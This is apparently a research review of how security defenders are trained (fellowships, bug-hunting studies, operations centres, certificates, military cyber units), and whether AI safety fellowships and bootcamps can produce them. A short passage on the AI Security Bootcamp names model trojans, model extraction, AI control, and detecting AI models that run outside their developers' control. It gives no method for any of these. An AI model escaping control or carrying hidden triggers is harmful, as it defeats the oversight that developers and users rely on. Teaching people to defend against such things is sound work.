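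So the limit extends beyond security to people who want to make AI models safer, the work MATS exists to support. The interviewees saw something similar in government, where much of the important knowledge about timing, personal relations and bureaucracy is tacit, and they recommended placing fellows in real policy work. Similarly, an alumnus in the 2024 survey thought they would plausibly have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, because the technical problems there were harder and the work at MATS was faster and less deep.

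Security is the easier case in one respect, because thousands of organisations have networks to defend, while only a frontier company has a frontier model to build into a product. A bank or a cloud provider can teach someone to trace an intruder through the logs, and a frontier company can hire that person later. Security operations in general can be studied outside frontier labs, although this may be less true of defending model weights on very large computing clusters.

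In another respect, security is harder to practise in a fellowship. The interviewees suggested that fellows work on large shared codebases, proposing changes for others to review, as in a company. This would imitate ordinary engineering reasonably well, because a reviewer can reject a bad change before it harms anyone. But an intrusion can do harm before anyone reviews the response to it, and no programme can schedule a real one for fellows to practise on. An independent fellowship also can't give anyone access to a company's production systems, as Google could for the employee on its security rotation.

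### Many fellowships, few of them for security

Like MATS, the wider system of fellowships has grown. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring and training, reports that 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to finish AI safety research fellowships that year, but does not show how this number was derived. Many of the programmes admit fewer than 3 percent of applicants, yet many also take fewer fellows than they have room for. This is consistent with there being fewer suitable applicants than places, although the review also cites hurried and somewhat random selection as a cause.

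By contrast, the review found "very few programs" for AI security. Its author had been in the field for four months and relied heavily on Kidd and MATS, so it is not an independent check on MATS's own studies. But it draws on evidence about security that those studies lack. Respondents to a 2023 survey often said AI safety particularly needed information security experts. A more recent analysis found that AI companies asked for information security skills in nearly half of their vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board. 80,000 Hours chooses which vacancies to list and recommends security as a career, so the share among all the companies' vacancies may be much lower. Even so, employers wanted a skill that the fellowships had largely not taught.

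This gap makes it harder to judge the claim that fellowships could not supply security staff. If several hundred people had been through security fellowships and none could defend a real system, the format would look hopeless. But most of the 2,000 or more fellows went to programmes designed to produce researchers, so we can learn very little from their careers about what a programme designed to produce defenders would achieve.

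The review's author thought that starting more security programmes would probably be worthwhile, depending on how AI models that find software flaws change the work. The author also wanted new fellowships to recruit more senior people, which is consistent with employers telling MATS that they need fewer junior technical staff than before. A security fellowship that followed this advice would redirect experienced defenders, so it could grow only as fast as other organisations trained them.

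## How security practitioners learn and what their certificates show

Researchers have studied how people learn security on the job by interviewing people who look for software flaws, watching them work, and taking jobs alongside analysts who respond to attacks. The studies are small, and several included only people who were already skilled, but they consistently describe people learning from real systems and from one another.

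### Finding flaws in software

In a 2018 study described in *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery* (Votipka, 2020), Votipka and his colleagues interviewed 25 people who look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use. Ten were testers, who check their own company's software. The other 15 were hackers, here meaning outsiders who lawfully search other people's software, often for a reward called a bug bounty.

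The testers and hackers searched for security flaws in much the same way, but the hackers had seen a greater variety of them. The testers worked on one program or a few, and six had gained experience by coming across security flaws while looking for ordinary bugs. Thirteen of the hackers had learned in jobs, mostly specialised security ones, where they moved from one program to another. Eleven also searched real software as a hobby.

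All 15 hackers learned from published accounts of flaws that other people had found. One of them tests himself by opening the faulty version of the program and trying to spot the flaw before he reads the answer. Another spent a summer on a complex program and found nothing. He then read reports about similar programs, went back, and found a flaw in about a month. All the testers and 13 of the hackers had also learned from more experienced colleagues.

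Far fewer mentioned formal training. Seven hackers had learned from books, six from academic courses and one from a certification, and those who mentioned such training saw it only as preparation for practical work. But people may underrate what they learned early on. One hacker said he had not really understood where an attacker could get in until he wrote the core of an operating system for a course.

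A second study, *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019), suggests why variety is so useful. The researchers watched 16 reverse engineers, who work out what a program does, usually without its source code or documentation. Thirteen reconstructed a recent job, and three whose usual work was confidential demonstrated their methods on a practice program. The engineers first got an overview of the program, then scanned promising parts, and finally ran experiments to check their guesses. Fifteen of them formed guesses by recognising something they had seen before. One, examining malicious software, noticed the web addresses of Microsoft, Google and Bing next to code that opened connections. He concluded that the program was checking whether it was online, because he had often seen malicious software do this. Engineers who recognised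 nothing used cruder methods, such as starting with the largest section of code.

The researchers required every participant to have at least three years' experience, so the study can't show that a newcomer needs that much. Happe and Cito (2023), in *Understanding Hackers' Work*, set a similar condition when they interviewed 12 people in Central Europe who are paid to attack their clients' systems. The interviewees had worked for nine years on average, and nine of them had both a bachelor's and a master's degree. They thought it helped to spend two or three years in other IT work before entering security.

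This evidence is encouraging for fellowships because the hackers were outsiders who had learned on real programs without any company letting them into its production systems. A fellow can do the same by downloading widely used software, looking for flaws and reporting them. Lack of access makes operations very hard to teach in a fellowship, but it is much less of an obstacle here. Time may still be an obstacle, since one hacker who had chosen difficult targets because few others could attack them found nothing in his first year.

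### Inside the operations centre

Many large organisations have a security operations centre, a team of analysts who watch the network for signs of attack, often around the clock. Little of what these analysts know is written down, and they have little time for interviews, so a group of American researchers trained computing students in anthropological fieldwork and had them work as analysts. *A Tale of Three Security Operation Centers* (Sundaramurthy, Case and colleagues, 2014) describes what three students saw in roughly their first two months at two companies and a university. The project grew to cover four years in five centres, according to *Bringing Anthropology into Cybersecurity* (Ou, Wesch and McHugh, 2015).

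At the first company, whose centre monitored about 350,000 devices, new analysts began with reading and practical tasks on subjects such as network protocols. They then spent a few weeks watching experienced analysts handle alerts and asking questions, before handling alerts themselves while the experienced analysts watched. This took at least two months. At the second company, newcomers watched a senior analyst for a few days before taking on simple cases, and got harder ones as they improved. Training ended when the senior analyst and the manager agreed to end it. The university's staff did not think people learned much by sitting and taking notes, so new analysts helped with the work, for example by changing a large set of firewall rules with a colleague.

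One case at the first company shows what newcomers learn. An analyst saw an alert that someone had downloaded a file that exploited a flaw in Java, a common programming system. The analyst visited the website it came from and found an odd page with a single link. The analyst checked the file offered there with malware scanners, and most classified it as malicious. A careful beginner could have done all this by following a checklist. But attackers had previously taken over whole groups of machines in that kind of network segment, so the operations manager asked the analyst to search the records of all the neighbouring machines. Several were sending and receiving suspicious traffic. Even a talented newcomer to the company would have had no reason to expect this.

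The students' experience is also the best evidence so far against the broadest version of the claim about fellowships. Two of the three were undergraduates, and within about two months all were doing defensive work on production systems. They were also doing research at the time, so their placements had much in common with a research fellowship. More recently, *Non Disruptive Disruption*, a 2026 paper, used the same arrangement. Two graduate researchers spent six months inside a company's operations centre, with the backing of someone who worked there, studying how analysts could use language models. Organisations can evidently give short-term researchers access to their defenders if they want to.

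But these placements had limits. At the first company, junior analysts had about three minutes to deal with an alert before passing it on for closer study, and separate teams investigated serious incidents. Junior analysts who did well could apply to join those teams after two years. The researchers did not test whether any student could have led the response to an intrusion. A frontier AI company might also hesitate to give a visitor the same access, since one person with bad intentions could do far more damage there than at a university.

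Some tacit knowledge can become explicit. Sundaramurthy (2017), in *An Anthropological Study of Security Operations Centers to Improve Operational Efficiency*, described turning what analysts knew into a system for detecting phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. Newcomers can then use the result without years of experience. But the researchers had to work in the centres for a long time to learn what to write down, and attackers change their methods.

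### What competitions teach

Hacking competitions let people practise without needing access to real systems or taking the risks of attacking them. In the most common kind, called "capture the flag", the organisers plant a flaw in a program and hide a piece of text behind it. A competitor who exploits the flaw can read the text and submit it for points.

Many experts value these competitions. Thirteen of the 15 hackers in the 2018 study had learned from them or from similar exercises, and one said the exercises remove distracting detail and let people measure their progress. Most of Happe and Cito's interviewees also seem to have taken part, and found that skills carried over from competitions to work and vice versa. But specialists in fields such as industrial control systems considered the exercises introductory and shallow.

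For *HackEd*, Votipka, Zhang and Mazurek reviewed 31 popular online security exercises and completed 313 of their challenges. Every exercise had learners attack something, but only five had them write secure code or fix faulty code. Only nine included a program as complex as real software. Thirty taught learners how to use a technique, but only six explained when to use it and five explained why. The review did not measure how much anyone learned from the exercises.

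The organisers had sensible reasons for keeping things simple. Realistic programs are hard to build, and those who ran Google's competition also pointed out that finding the right place to look can be mostly luck, or can require competitors to spend most of a weekend building infrastructure. They wanted competitors to spend their time on the more enjoyable part, solving the problem. In real work, though, someone has to do the searching, and the reverse engineers relied heavily on experience to decide where to look. Competitors also know that there is a flaw to find, whereas an analyst looking at an alert doesn't, and most of the analyst's skill may lie in recognising that nothing is wrong.

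Some exercises, such as iCTF, come closer to defence. All the teams run identical copies of faulty services on a shared network. Each team attacks the others while repairing its own copies, and can watch the network traffic to see how rivals are trying to get in. A fellowship could easily run something similar to give fellows practice at working under pressure against live opponents. However, nobody outside the game depends on the services, and a team that takes one offline by mistake loses only points.

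Beginners also need a lot of help to benefit from exercises. In *I'm trying to learn. . . and I'm shooting myself in the foot*, Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues watched 37 beginners make 51 attempts to break into small programs, with an hour for each attempt. The researchers had switched off the usual protections and handed out a sheet with all the commands the beginners would need. Every ten minutes they gave a hint, first naming the flaw, then showing where it was, and later explaining how to begin the attack. Even so, the beginners succeeded in only 41 percent of attempts. They often didn't know the right words to search for online, and when they found a relevant page, they had trouble applying it to the program.

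An hour is too short to show what these people could have done after ten weeks. But a mentor could resolve most of their difficulties in a minute by naming the problem or pointing out a misunderstanding. This supports the fellowship format, at least for learning to attack software, but also suggests that an hour or so a week with a mentor may be too little for a complete beginner.

University teachers have also tested competitions in class. *Impact of Capture The Flag (CTF)-style vs. Traditional Exercises* (2022) compared competition-style and traditional homework in an introductory security course. The competition-style work motivated students more, but their scores on the related exam questions did not differ significantly. The exam did not test whether students could defend a system. Better motivation could still matter in the long run, because people who enjoy the work may practise more.

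### Self-taught hackers and the security mindset

Attackers and defenders learned without any formal programme for decades. Bratus, Arce and colleagues (2014) recalled that practical hacking grew out of small conventions and an informal "hacker curriculum" before it became an industry. Three of the 16 reverse engineers had no qualification beyond high school. People like them show that it is possible to become good at this without a degree, a certificate or a fellowship, but not that it can happen quickly, since these three had between four and ten years' experience. "Self-taught" is slightly misleading, because the hackers learned a lot from colleagues, online communities and each other's reports.

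It is less clear whether anyone can teach the security mindset. The security expert Bruce Schneier gave an example of it in a 2008 essay. A friend who had opened an ant farm was surprised that the manufacturer would send ants by post. Schneier was more interested that it would send them to any address a customer wrote on the card. He suspected that this way of thinking is much harder to teach than a subject such as cryptography, but he was encouraged that Tadayoshi Kohno was trying to teach it in a course at the University of Washington. Kohno's students wrote security reviews of everyday things, including traffic lights and safe deposit boxes, on a public blog.

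The course lasted one academic quarter, about as long as a short fellowship, and the reviews showed that students could think like attackers when they were assigned to. Schneier offered no evidence on whether they still did so years later, when they were busy and nobody had asked them to. A defender needs the mindset most at such times, for instance when a colleague proposes a convenient new way to share files.

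Other teachers have students work on real software instead of imagined attacks. *A Structured Approach to Student-Discovered Bugs and Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a university course project in which students looked for flaws in such software and learned to report them. Its authors thought that students who had tested only their own or their classmates' programs lacked practical skills. The project supports the view that a short programme can teach people to find flaws in real software.

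### Two certificates

A company hiring a defender usually can't watch candidates work for two months first, so it may look for certificates. Two well-known certificates test very different things.

The professional body ISC2 awards the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) certification. Under the 2025 rules, candidates had up to three hours to answer 100 to 150 questions, mostly multiple choice, on eight areas including risk management, network security and secure software development. They also needed five years of paid work in at least two of those areas, although a suitable degree or another approved certificate could replace one year. Someone with an ISC2 certification, or ISC2 itself, had to confirm their experience. People who passed the exam without enough experience could become Associates of ISC2 and had six years to gain the rest.

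The OSCP, or OffSec Certified Professional, is a certificate from the training company OffSec that requires no work experience. In 2025, candidates had just under 24 hours to break into a set of computers on a private network while a supervisor watched remotely. They then had 24 hours to write a report explaining how they did it. Since late 2024, OffSec has also given those who pass a second title, OSCP+, which expires after three years unless renewed.

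Critics of certificates object that exams like the CISSP's measure knowledge rather than ability. A candidate may correctly answer that a responder should preserve evidence, then panic during a real intrusion and wipe the affected server. Defenders can reply that this is why ISC2 also requires experience, and why it gives people who pass the exam without that experience the separate title of Associate. They can add that much security work, such as writing policy or reviewing network designs, depends on broad knowledge.

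The reply is only partly convincing, because five years in a job don't guarantee five years of learning. Bloomfield warns about security teams that exist mainly to satisfy regulators. Someone could spend five years on such a team and meet the CISSP's requirement without ever having dealt with a capable attacker.

The objection applies less to a hands-on exam such as the OSCP, because candidates must break into systems to pass. But the exam tests attack rather than defence, and the examiners have made sure that there is a way in. Passing does not show that a candidate can notice an intruder, keep a service running for customers, or persuade colleagues to change how they work.

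Preparing for a certificate can still teach people something. Someone who studies for the CISSP will learn about parts of security that their job never touches, and someone who practises for the OSCP will break into many training machines before the exam. Employers can encourage people to prepare. The university in Sundaramurthy and colleagues' study was considering requiring certificates for promotion. Preparing for a hands-on exam builds some skill, and the certificate is evidence of that skill, whereas the CISSP is mostly evidence of experience gained at work. Preparing for either certificate doesn't build the judgement that people develop by dealing with real incidents.

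Certificates are probably most useful at the start of a career. Bloomfield says they aren't mandatory but may help someone get a first job, especially without a degree, and that their value depends on the provider's reputation. His examples of well-regarded certificates include the OSCP but not the CISSP, which makes sense in advice for newcomers, who could not yet hold the CISSP in full. For an employer that knows little about security, such as Open Philanthropy in 2018, a CISSP would have been some assurance that a candidate had worked in the field, but it would not have shown whether the candidate could adapt standard practice to the funder's unusual threats.

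### Five years against ten weeks

The CISSP requires five years of work, which is 10,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year. A fellowship of ten to twelve weeks at 40 hours a week is 400 to 480 hours, less than 5 percent of that. A MATS fellow who stayed for another full year would reach about 2,400 hours, less than a quarter of the CISSP requirement.

This is a large difference, but how much a person learns from an hour of work varies widely. The testers in the 2018 study kept returning to the same few programs, so they gained less useful experience from their jobs than the hackers did. An analyst who has sorted thousands of routine alerts will learn little from the next one. A fellow who works on a new problem each week and has an expert to correct mistakes could learn much more per hour.

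Other lessons take time however hard someone works. Serious intrusions are rare, and someone who installs a new control may wait months to find out that colleagues have been avoiding it. A fellowship can reduce this problem by having fellows study past incidents, much as the hackers learned from other people's reports, but the fellows will already know that an attack took place.

The count of hours also excludes what people knew when they started. An engineer who joins a fellowship after four years in security already has about 8,000 hours of experience, and the fellowship adds fewer than 500.

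The first company in Sundaramurthy and colleagues' study is a more useful comparison than the CISSP, because it judged when people were ready for particular work. Newcomers could handle first alerts on shift after two months of training, or roughly 350 hours. Good analysts became eligible for the team that investigated serious incidents after two years, or about 4,000 hours. A ten-week fellowship inside an operations centre would be long enough to prepare someone to handle first alerts, but not to investigate serious incidents.

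## Military and intelligence training of cyber operators, and security clearances

The United States armed forces need thousands of people who can break into computer networks or defend them, but cannot match what private employers pay for those skills. They therefore spend years training many of their own people and let them work against real opponents. They are among the few organisations that try to give beginners experience with state attackers. RAND wanted people with that experience at its higher security levels.

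### The Cyber Mission Force

According to *H4CKER5 WANTED* (Libicki, Senty and Pollak, 2014), a RAND study of the market for security staff, American officials began to treat network security as urgent after 2007. That year, Estonia suffered cyberattacks and it was revealed that Chinese intruders had entered the Pentagon's systems. In 2012 the Pentagon planned a Cyber Mission Force of 133 teams, with places for nearly 6,200 people, and began building them in 2013. Some teams attack networks in support of military operations, some defend the country against serious cyberattacks, and some protect the military's own systems. All the teams work under US Cyber Command, but the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps recruit their members.

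*DOD Training* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, describes four phases of training for the military's cyber teams. In the first, each service gives recruits basic training and teaches them a specialty, which need not involve computers, since the teams also use linguists and intelligence analysts. In the second, recruits take courses for a particular job on a team. Every intelligence analyst, for example, takes the same 14 courses. In the third, the team trains together in exercises, and Cyber Command has also let teams count real operations towards this phase. The fourth keeps the team's skills up to date. A team must certify again every two years, or sooner if half its members have changed.

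Operators still have much to learn after they qualify. Lieutenant General William Hartman, then Cyber Command's acting head, described the later stages to senators in January 2026 (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department's Cyber Force Generation Plan*, 2026). Operators carry out a series of operations, rise from basic to journeyman to master, and supervise less experienced operators. Cyber Command had not produced many masters, which Hartman blamed on slow training and certification.

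### Up to three years for one job

The military's longest and most expensive cyber training is for the interactive on-net operator, who works live inside an opponent's network. GAO's *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022) reports that this training and the certification that follows take from one to nearly three years. Army, Air Force and Marine Corps officials put the cost at $220,000 to $500,000 per person. GAO could not estimate the cost itself because it varies with the training contract and the number of students. A new Air Force officer might spend six to nine months on a general cyber course before training for this role, and take about three years in total to reach certification, as long as 15 ten-week fellowships.

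Some of the three years that military training takes is spent waiting. Army officials told GAO about long breaks between courses and delays between choosing candidates and sending them for training. In 2025 GAO also found that some of the services' training courses may overlap. A better organised programme could probably be faster, but nobody has shown that one could do it in ten weeks.

People with relevant knowledge can train in less time. Between 2013 and 2018, members of the Cyber Mission Force made about 700 requests to skip courses because of their experience, and Cyber Command excused about 85 percent of the applicants from at least one. Libicki and colleagues also described a defence contractor with roughly 100,000 employees, half of them scientists or engineers. It put thousands through a two-week security course, then gave the most talented further education that ended with six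 to nine months of focused training. By then, about 2,000 employees counted as security professionals.

The contractor's programme was about as long as a fellowship with an extension, so it is some of the better evidence that a short course can turn engineers into defenders. But the contractor chose trainees from a huge technical workforce and could train them for the systems it wanted them to protect, and only the contractor assessed the results.

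### What the military can offer a trainee

The military pays trainees a salary for years and can wait for a return on their training. The NSA can too. It was the country's largest employer of security professionals when Libicki and colleagues interviewed its staff. About 80 percent of its recruits came in at entry level, and some then spent up to three years in its internal schools. The NSA could afford this because few people left. Smaller employers feared that anyone they trained at such expense would leave for another job.

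The fear of losing trained staff to other employers need not stop a charitable funder, which wants its fellows to work for somebody else. A funder could pay for a two-year security apprenticeship if it found an organisation willing to host one. Funders choose how long fellowships last, so the usual length is a poor reason to say that fellowships could never train defenders.

Legal authority is much harder for a funder to buy. Breaking into computers without permission is a crime in the United States and most other countries. A private tester can attack a client who has agreed to it, but only a government can authorise someone to break into a foreign intelligence service's network. Vice Admiral Heidi Berg, who leads the Navy's cyber command, cites this authority as one of the military's attractions for recruits, according to DefenseScoop's *‘The fight is on’*, a March 2026 report from a cyber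 workforce conference. Most of the people with attack experience whom RAND wanted at level 4 will therefore have to come from governments or their contractors.

Trainees can also learn from classified accounts of what attackers do. Hartman told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Chinese intruders use commands and features already present in a network, so their activity looks like legitimate traffic. Security specialists call this "living off the land". A defender who has seen many such cases is more likely to recognise the next one. Cyber Command wants to pass what its offensive operators learn to its defenders immediately, and to use lessons from both offensive and defensive operations to train the whole force.

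Some companies have this knowledge too. The contractor in the RAND study had ten years of data on intrusions into its network, and used it to work out who wanted its secrets and how they operated. State hackers have attacked Google since at least 2009. A fellow could learn a lot from such a company's records if it agreed to share them.

Experienced operators teach by supervising real work. A supervisor can stop a trainee before they make a mistake, whereas a mentor who meets a fellow for an hour a week hears about it afterward. This supervision takes a lot of expert time, and the military has few master operators to spare. MATS found a similar shortage of people who could supervise researchers.

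### Staffing and retention

The Pentagon declared all 133 teams fully operational in May 2018. By November, many no longer had all the trained people they needed. GAO found that commanders had concentrated on reaching the milestone, and officials said that the services had moved people between teams. The head of Cyber Command had told Congress in April that much work remained to make the teams' members proficient. A count of a fellowship's graduates could similarly overstate how many people are fully trained.

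Later figures look healthier overall, but some jobs were short of staff. In fiscal year 2021 the Army had filled 98 percent of the posts in its main enlisted cyber specialty. But people in that specialty do eight different jobs for Cyber Command, and its officials told GAO that three of the most valuable were critically short of staff. The Marine Corps had filled only 56 percent of its posts for enlisted cyber defenders.

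Many operators left soon after they became useful. According to a summary from the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name for the Department of Defense), an operator might spend three years in an important cyber post and then have to move to an unrelated one. Their skills faded, and many left for well-paid private jobs. Marines who trained as on-net operators had about 13 months of their initial commitment left when they finished training. Sometimes an Army officer took a year-long course costing hundreds of thousands of dollars and left the service soon afterwards. The Navy and Air Force required three more years of service.

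The Pentagon is now trying to keep people by letting them stay in cyber work and paying more for skill. In October 2026 it introduced a scheme that rewards basic, senior and master operators in five jobs. The scheme would also have cut some people's pay by $100 to $1,000 a month, so the Pentagon let them keep the older rates for a year (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP 'transition plan'*). The Pentagon said that more than 21 percent of the Cyber Mission Force had earned higher qualifications since it announced the scheme in June, but refused to give details, citing security. A fifth of the force can hardly have become much more skilled in four months, so some of the rise probably came from people getting certificates for things they could already do.

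Better pay may not be enough. Phillips (2026) argued in *The Pentagon Still Cannot Manage Cyber Talent at Scale* that the military has good tests and qualifications but no system that connects training, postings and promotion across a career. A commentary in Real Clear Defense (2026) blamed the lack of a separate military service for cyber operations. Berg accepts that some people will leave. She told the conference she had hoped to keep a young non-commissioned officer with almost ten years' service, until she heard what a private company was offering. She thought such moves also contributed to national security.

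Frontier companies can hire cyber operators who leave the military. If three companies each wanted ten people with experience of state-level operations, they would need 30, equal to about half a percent of the Cyber Mission Force's 6,200 positions. The pool of suitable people is much smaller than 6,200, because linguists, analysts and beginners fill many of those positions. Libicki and colleagues found in 2014 that the shortage of security staff was mostly in the top 1 to 5 percent, among people who could detect a state's intruders or find hidden flaws in software. The highest-paid were more likely to be in their thirties than their twenties. Still, the companies would need only 30 people, and they can pay far more than the armed forces. They may find it harder to recognise the right people, because those people's best work is secret.

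### Unit 8200

Israel puts young people to work sooner and selects them from most of an age group. Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence and hacking unit, screens teenagers before they begin compulsory service at about 18. It looks for aptitude more than qualifications, gives those it picks several months of intensive courses, and then assigns them to real intelligence work. Most serve for two or three years, and some sign on for longer. Former members helped found large security companies, including Check Point and Palo Alto Networks. Their success is weak evidence for the training, because such carefully selected people might have done well anyway, and the unit's secrecy keeps outsiders from making a fair comparison. But the unit shows that talented beginners can do serious work within a year or so if an organisation trains them full time and trusts them with real tasks. A fellowship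 could copy the aptitude tests and perhaps some of the courses, but it can choose only among people who apply. Cyber Command has the same limitation, and plans to offer an aptitude test at recruiting stations and to people already serving in other specialties.

### Who can get a clearance

Most of this work requires a security clearance. In the United States, only citizens can ordinarily hold one. The government occasionally gives a foreigner with rare skills limited access to specific classified information, but not to anything classified Top Secret, the highest level.

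A person can get a security clearance only if a government agency, or a company that the government has approved for classified work, sponsors them for a job that requires access. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators check the answers and may interview friends and neighbours before an official makes the decision. In early 2025 the fastest 90% of Top Secret clearances took about eight months on average. Some people receive temporary access sooner, but a ten-week fellowship would usually end long before the decision arrived.

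Slow clearances are also a problem for the armed forces. Officials gave them as one reason the Cyber Mission Force's teams were unready in 2018, and Marine Corps officials later gave them as a reason for unfilled posts. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who runs the command that defends the military's networks, complained to the conference that ordinary government hiring could take six months, by which time talented candidates had taken other jobs. His own team had made 47 conditional offers at one event and brought in 32 people within three weeks. It could hardly have done that if all 32 had needed new Top Secret clearances before starting.

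People lose their access to classified information when they leave the job that required it. For about two years afterwards, a new employer with classified work can usually have their clearance restored without a full new investigation. The duty to keep secrets lasts for life. So a former operator who joins an AI company brings habits and judgement, but can't tell colleagues the classified details of past operations and no longer learns about new ones.

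Clearance investigators do not test skill, so a translator with a Top Secret clearance may know nothing about networks, and a brilliant foreign engineer may be unable to get a clearance. Their judgement about trust can also be wrong. Edward Snowden held a clearance when he copied a large number of the NSA's secrets and gave them to journalists in 2013.

### Clearances inside an AI company

Most people who defend a frontier AI company, including incident responders, do not need a clearance, because the company's logs, servers and model weights are not classified. The jobs that do need one involve the government directly, such as running a model on a classified network, helping an agency test a model with classified material, or receiving classified warnings about foreign hackers.

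These warnings could be important at RAND's higher levels. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign service has found a flaw in equipment that a frontier company uses. If the agency may tell only cleared staff, the company needs at least one such person who knows its systems well enough to understand the warning. That person must then get the equipment replaced without telling uncleared colleagues why. An agency can often avoid the problem by removing the sensitive details and sending a version that anyone may read, but this takes time, and the version may omit something the engineers needed.

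Frontier companies recruit many of their staff from abroad, so requiring clearances across the board would exclude many capable people, including some whom the company already trusts with its weights. US law also generally forbids employers from favouring citizens over permanent residents and refugees, unless a law or government contract requires it. A company would do better to keep a small cleared group and open its other security jobs to everyone. A fellowship programme that took only people with clearances would likewise lose much of its international applicant pool and gain little, since its fellows couldn't use classified material without an approved place to work on it.

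Thiergart and colleagues left open the harder question of whether a company can find a foreign spy among its own employees without government help. Official background checks might catch some people whom a private check would miss. But a government vetting foreigners for AI companies would need a way to check their lives abroad, and the governments best able to help might be the ones that sent the spies.

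### Where government experience fits badly

Some military habits will not suit an AI company. A commander can order people to leave their phones outside, use only approved software and wait for permission to change a system. Researchers at a frontier company expect to install new tools and move large amounts of data every day, and they can resign if security becomes unbearable. Someone who has only worked under orders may have had little practice in persuading people to accept restrictions. Former operators who spent their careers on offense may know how to break into a network but have never had to keep one running for millions of customers.

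The military's teaching is not always ahead of industry's. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, told the Senate committee that training developed internally is "probably always going to be slow", and that the Pentagon was missing out on the best courses from companies and universities. A new training centre is supposed to buy or borrow these courses, but Cyber Command does not expect it to be fully operational until mid-2031. Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* that the Pentagon now also intends to make AI a basic part of training for its cybersecurity staff.

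Many leading defenders never worked for a government. They learned at technology companies, at security firms or by looking for flaws in public software, and some have fought off state hackers. The armed forces also rely on skills learned in civilian jobs. Hartman told the senators that part-time troops from the Delaware and Maryland Air National Guard serve in one of Cyber Command's most elite organisations and bring "deep expertise" from their civilian work.

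## The AI Security Bootcamp and the Heron fellowship

The AI Security Bootcamp has tried two ways of training people in both AI and security. In London in August 2025, it taught security to people who already knew AI, and in Singapore in April 2026, it taught AI to people with a security background. The Heron AI Security Fellowship, which shares a senior staff member with the Singapore bootcamp, also recruits experienced security professionals, but gives them research projects instead of lessons.

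### Security basics in London

Pranav Gade, a research engineer at the AI company Conjecture, created the bootcamp to connect AI safety with security. Gade, Michelfeit and Li (2025) announced the first edition in *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp*, offering 20 places, mainly to AI safety researchers and engineers near the start of their security training. They wanted people who cared about AI safety, had worked with deep learning (the method behind today's AI models) and could program in Python, but they did not require security experience. Applicants filled in a form, took a simple coding test and talked to an organiser. Open Philanthropy supported the programme, which covered travel, housing and weekday meals.

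The course had three parts. The first introduced cryptography, Linux security, and ways to break network protocols. The second was about protecting the machines and software that AI runs on, and included a case study on supply chains, where an attacker can tamper with a component before the victim installs it. The third covered attacks on models, including trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers. A typical day began with a lecture or a close look at a real vulnerability, and participants then programmed in pairs until dinner. After three weeks they could stay for a fourth to build a defence, reproduce a well-known attack in a controlled environment, or try to break into a system with permission.

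The three weeks came to about 120 hours at eight hours a day, or 160 with the final project. At the first company that Sundaramurthy and colleagues studied, new analysts trained for about 350 hours before handling first alerts on their own. The London participants had to cover many more subjects in less than half that time, and security operations was only one topic in the second part.

The organisers hoped participants would leave with a practised security mindset and use it in their own projects, but didn't promise to turn anyone into a defender. That mindset could help a researcher designing a system to monitor AI agents, even one who never responds to an intrusion. 80,000 Hours observes that leaders in AI safety sometimes don't realise that their ideas overlap with existing security work, and three weeks of training may well be enough to correct that.

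### Frontier AI in Singapore

The Singapore edition lasted seven days and had room for 10 to 12 people. The organisers published two versions of their call for applications. One set a minimum of five years of hands-on security experience, in areas such as incident response or threat intelligence (the study of attackers and their methods). The other, *AI Security Bootcamp Singapore call for applications*, set no minimum and encouraged anyone with a strong background in one of the course's subjects to apply. Neither required experience with machine learning, because participants would learn the basics from preparatory work before arriving. Applicants did a short work exercise and had a 30-minute interview. The organisers favoured people interested in frontier AI risk, in failures with very serious consequences, or in work involving sophisticated attackers. They covered the course and accommodation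 but offered only limited help with travel.

The organisers dropped the introduction to cryptography, Linux and networks, which most security professionals would have found too easy. They kept the attacks on models and added a good deal about catastrophic risk. On the first day, participants were to analyse the threats to an AI system that they would attack and defend later in the week. One day included RAND's report on model weights, and another dealt with data centres and the vetting of staff. The last day covered AI control, meaning safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them, and ways to check whether countries were keeping to an AI treaty.

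Apart from a session on detecting AI models that run outside their developers' control, the timetable had little on responding to intrusions. The organisers could leave out intrusion response because they were recruiting people who had learned it at work. They also promised advice on getting jobs at AI companies, in government and at research institutions, so the bootcamp was openly meant to redirect people who were already skilled.

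The bootcamp attracted some suitable participants. *AI Safety x Cybersecurity Meetup*, the announcement of a public event during the week, lists participants from the security staff of Meta, Microsoft, LinkedIn, IBM and the games company Niantic, as well as doctoral researchers from Cambridge and Berkeley. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser had recommended large technology companies as places to train. Staff from such companies were willing to spend a week learning about frontier AI, even if few would have left their jobs for a ten-week fellowship.

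### Why the audience changed

The change of audience fits 80,000 Hours' judgement that AI is easier to learn than security. The two courses' lengths don't establish that AI takes only a third as long to teach, however. The organisers may have chosen seven days because a security engineer with a job can take one week off more easily than three. Participants in Singapore also had to do the preparatory work, and nobody has published how long it took. They needed to learn only enough about AI to recognise threats to it, which is much less than training a model requires.

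Several other things changed between the two editions. Nitzan Shulman, head of cyber security at the Heron AI Security Initiative, which works mainly with security professionals, joined as security lead. A local group, the Singapore AI Safety Hub, helped to run the course. The week overlapped with Black Hat Asia, a large security conference, and ended two days before another, DEF CON Singapore. The organisers pointed out that people could combine the bootcamp with DEF CON in one trip. With so many security professionals about to visit the city, recruiting them made sense regardless of what had happened in London.

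Money may have mattered too. Training 20 people for three weeks takes 60 person-weeks, five times as many as training 12 people for one week. The call for Singapore does not name a funder, so outsiders can't tell whether the organisers chose a smaller course or could not afford a larger one.

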